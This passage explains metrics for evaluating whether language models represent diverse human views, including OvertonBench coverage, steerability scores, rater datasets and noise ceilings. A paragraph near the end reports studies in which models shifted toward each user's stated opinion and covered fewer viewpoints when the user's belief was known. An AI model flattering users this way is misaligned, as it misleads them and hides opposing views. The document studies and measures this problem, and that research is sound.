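These numbers are also easier to interpret alongside the distance between two groups of people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with survey respondents in several countries. The Jensen-Shannon distance between Llama 2 13B and American respondents was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 after. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26, so even the base model was further from American opinion than Japanese respondents were.

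The measured fit depends on how researchers obtain the model's percentage for each option. They can read each option's probability from the model, sample many answers, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. In Jang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, the estimates were much more accurate than simulated answers. A developer who reports only the estimates can show that the model is able to estimate how common minority views are, but users may still never see those views in its answers.

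### Accuracy for each person and group

A distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers does not measure whether the model matches each answer to the right person. If the data identify the annotators, an evaluator can calculate accuracy for each person or group, but must then decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model predicts the choices of a 90 per cent majority with 95 per cent accuracy and those of a 10 per cent minority with 30 per cent accuracy. Averaging over people gives 88.5 per cent, averaging over groups gives 62.5 per cent, and accuracy for the worst-served group is 30 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani advise choosing the average that fits the claim the evaluator is making.

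The worst-group figure is sensitive to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 70 per cent for each of twenty groups and the evaluator tests 25 choices per group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 52 per cent. Adding small groups lowers it further, and a developer can raise it by merging groups. Readers need the size of each group to interpret the figure.

Low accuracy may also mean that a group's choices are hard to predict. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring minority regret, the utility a group loses by not having the model that would serve it best. Suppose a chatbot gives short answers 98.3 per cent of the time, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the length she wants and 0 from the other. Regret is then 0.983 for those who want long answers and 0.017 for those who want short ones. Regret is zero for people who don't care about length, however unpredictable their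 choices.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of scores that runs from average welfare to the welfare of the worst-off person. Each person's utility u enters the formula

w = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average of people's utilities. When α is 1, it is the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest utility. Suppose 60 per cent of people always want short answers, 40 per cent always want long ones, and each person's utility is the share of answers that are the length they prefer. The score is then highest when the model gives short answers 100 per cent of the time if α is 0, 60 per cent if α is 1, and close to 50 per cent if α is very large. Matching the population's proportions is therefore the best policy only at one level of concern about inequality, α = 1.

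For other values of α, the best odds of a short answer are 1.5^(1/α). If the reference model favours neither length, the RLHF solution has the same form, with beta in place of α. A developer who sets beta to 0.1 therefore gets 98.3 per cent short answers, which is what someone with very little concern for inequality between the camps would choose. This interpretation again requires comparing utilities between people.

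### Covering, steering and matching

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims for a model that serves people with different views. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a given perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

OvertonBench tests the first aim. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked each of 1,208 Americans about three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight language models represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. A model's score is the share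 of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it gave 0.69, so the models missed partly different viewpoints. The score gives rare and common viewpoints equal weight. On gun control, an answer that covered two of six viewpoints would score 0.33, although about two-thirds of participants held one of those two. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by how many people hold them. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.524 on this version, the score for covering only the largest group on every question, possibly because members of large groups disagree about whether an answer represents them.

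Human studies are slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on 15 of the questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but their test replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. The rank correlation between the judge's published scores for all eight models and the human scores is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in the judge's scores but seventh in the human scores.

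A model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. An answer with all six real views and six invented ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. Validity matters more once developers train models for coverage, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with small models.

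A model's answers can become more alike even as each one covers more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that models trained or prompted to be helpful gave longer answers that combined material from several of the base model's answers. It attributes most of the apparent loss of variety to this combining and to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful text. Readers may therefore have lost little from some of the narrowing that other studies found after post-training.

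For steerability, evaluators can use OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, as *Modular Pluralism* (2024) did. They tell the model which group to represent and compare its answers with that group's. Wu and Bodhwani measure success as

Δ = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

where D is a distance such as total variation. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40, and the model's answers split 50 to 50 by default and 90 to 10 when it represents the group. The model has moved in the right direction, but the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, so Δ is −0.2. A test that only checked whether the answers changed would reward this exaggeration, which CoMPosT looks for in free text. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that invents differences will do badly on them.

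GlobalOpinionQA uses survey answers from people in many countries to test how well a model matches the distribution of people's answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names it and OpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks for this purpose. Benchmarks that draw on the same surveys can overlap, so training a model on one may expose it to answers used in another.

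Multiple-choice questions also differ from what people usually ask a chatbot. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When asked to write as various personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of the topics people raised, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.11. Its coverage of perspectives, which combine several topics in one review, was considerably lower. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) instead compares generated texts with individual human responses, which avoids predefined categories and can reveal missing events or relationships in stories.

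### The ratings these measures need

Estimating vote shares requires many raters per item, measuring per-person accuracy requires knowing which annotator gave each rating, and separating stable preferences from random variation requires repeated ratings. Existing datasets usually meet only some of these requirements.

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets differ mainly in what people judge. In PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, people rate answers in their own conversations, so two people rarely judge the same answer. The data link the ratings to each person's profile, but Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators well. Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, has far more comparisons and gives some prompts to many people. Its developers also prompted models for varied answers, because people can't choose a view that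 is missing from the options.

| Dataset | Size | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries | Usually one |
| Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons from five countries | Ten or more for some prompts |
| MultiPref | 9,413 pairs | 4 |
| TL;DR, pairs with several raters | 3,217 pairs | 7.6 on average |
| Infinity-Chat | 31,250 judgements of answers and pairs | 25 |
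| OvertonBench | 28,992 ratings by 1,208 people | About 60 |

Jiang and colleagues used the Infinity-Chat collection to study repetitive answers. When a population is split 60 to 40 over a pair of answers, the share recorded from four raters has a standard error of 24 percentage points. The error falls to 10 points with 25 raters and 6 with 60. Four raters per pair can therefore support an average over thousands of pairs, but they give a very imprecise estimate for any single pair.

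More raters do not help if they come from the wrong population. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, with quotas for different groups and weights to correct imbalances. They cite an analysis showing that after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were.

### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is the best score a model could get, given the random variation in the human data. If 25 people from a population split 60/40 vote on a pair of options, the share choosing the majority option will differ from 60 per cent by about eight points on average. Even a perfect model would therefore have an average total variation distance of about 0.08 from the recorded votes. An evaluator can estimate this limit by comparing the votes of two groups of the same size.

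The consistency of a person's choices limits how accurately a model can predict them. Dong and colleagues define the potential gain from personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a single shared reward model and the consistency of each user's choices. They had no measure of consistency for the real annotators in TL;DR, but by analogy with questionnaires they doubt that it exceeds 0.9. If the limit were 90 per cent, personalisation could add only three to nine points for annotators who agree with the majority on 81 to 87 per cent of pairs, which fits the small differences between methods on that dataset.

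However, the rate at which people repeat their choices can be lower than the ceiling on a model's accuracy. Someone who picks the short answer 90 per cent of the time repeats her choice only 82 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts "short" is right 90 per cent of the time. If she instead has firm preferences on 64 per cent of questions and picks at random on the rest, she also repeats her choice 82 per cent of the time, but no model can be right more than 82 per cent of the time. A repeat rate of 82 per cent therefore puts the ceiling between 82 and 90 per cent.

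Test-retest correction divides a model's score by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. Park and colleagues' digital twins, built from interviews and surveys, matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers, while people matched 79.5 per cent of their own, so the twins' corrected score is 92 per cent. But giving everyone the most common answer, which uses no information about individuals, would score 75 per cent after correction. The interviews and surveys therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. For correlations, the usual correction divides by the square root of the answers' reliability. The weak correlation of 0.20 for other digital twins would rise only to 0.24 if people's answers had a reliability of 0.7.

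Without such checks, random error can be mistaken for pluralism. A chatbot that gives long answers 40 per cent of the time exactly matches a 60/40 split between short and long answers, even if the split comes only from careless rating. Repeated ratings would then show no stable differences between the annotators, but they would also show none if everyone were ambivalent. An evaluator who keeps only stable differences therefore discards ambivalence along with error. If the second rating comes much later, people may have changed their minds, which would look like inconsistency.

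### When a perfect match misrepresents everyone

A model can match a population's overall distribution of answers exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an answer 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two rates still correctly predicts 50 per cent overall, so the total variation distance between its predictions and the actual answers is zero for the population but 0.6 for each group.

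A model can predict the overall split correctly and still be wrong about every person. Suppose a hundred people are all ambivalent and choose short answers 60 per cent of the time, but the system's user models describe sixty of them as always wanting short answers and forty as always wanting long ones. The predicted share of short answers is exactly right, but all hundred descriptions are wrong. With only one recorded choice per person, the user models might even fit the data perfectly.

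Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model that agrees with each user also reproduces the spread of opinion among its users, even though none of them encounters a different view. In a small test, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's opinion on contested questions and gave poor reasons for changing position. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* likewise found that models covered fewer viewpoints when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Benchmarks that never state the user's opinion will miss these effects.

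### Questions with a right answer

When a question has a correct answer, a model should match the proportions of people's answers only if it is meant to predict survey responses. Suppose 30 per cent of people believe that antibiotics kill viruses. A chatbot that matched them would misinform three users in ten. Scored against people's answers, it would have a log loss of 0.61, while a chatbot that gave the correct answer 99 per cent of the time would have a log loss of 1.39. The scoring rule used to identify the overconfident model at the start of this section would therefore give the less truthful chatbot the better score.

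Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers, which can be conclusively verified or have overwhelming agreement, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive evidence or substantial public support. A popular falsehood could therefore count as reasonable unless developers add a rule to exclude it. The researchers allow for such rules and warn that a badly drawn Overton window creates false balance. They suggest that language models could state how much support each answer has, although they are not yet good at this.

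Evaluators have to separate questions of fact from questions of value before they score the answers, and many questions involve both. People who disagree about stricter gun laws may weigh freedom and safety differently, and a model can represent those views in proportion to how many people hold them. They may also disagree about whether earlier laws reduced murders, and on that question the model should follow the evidence.
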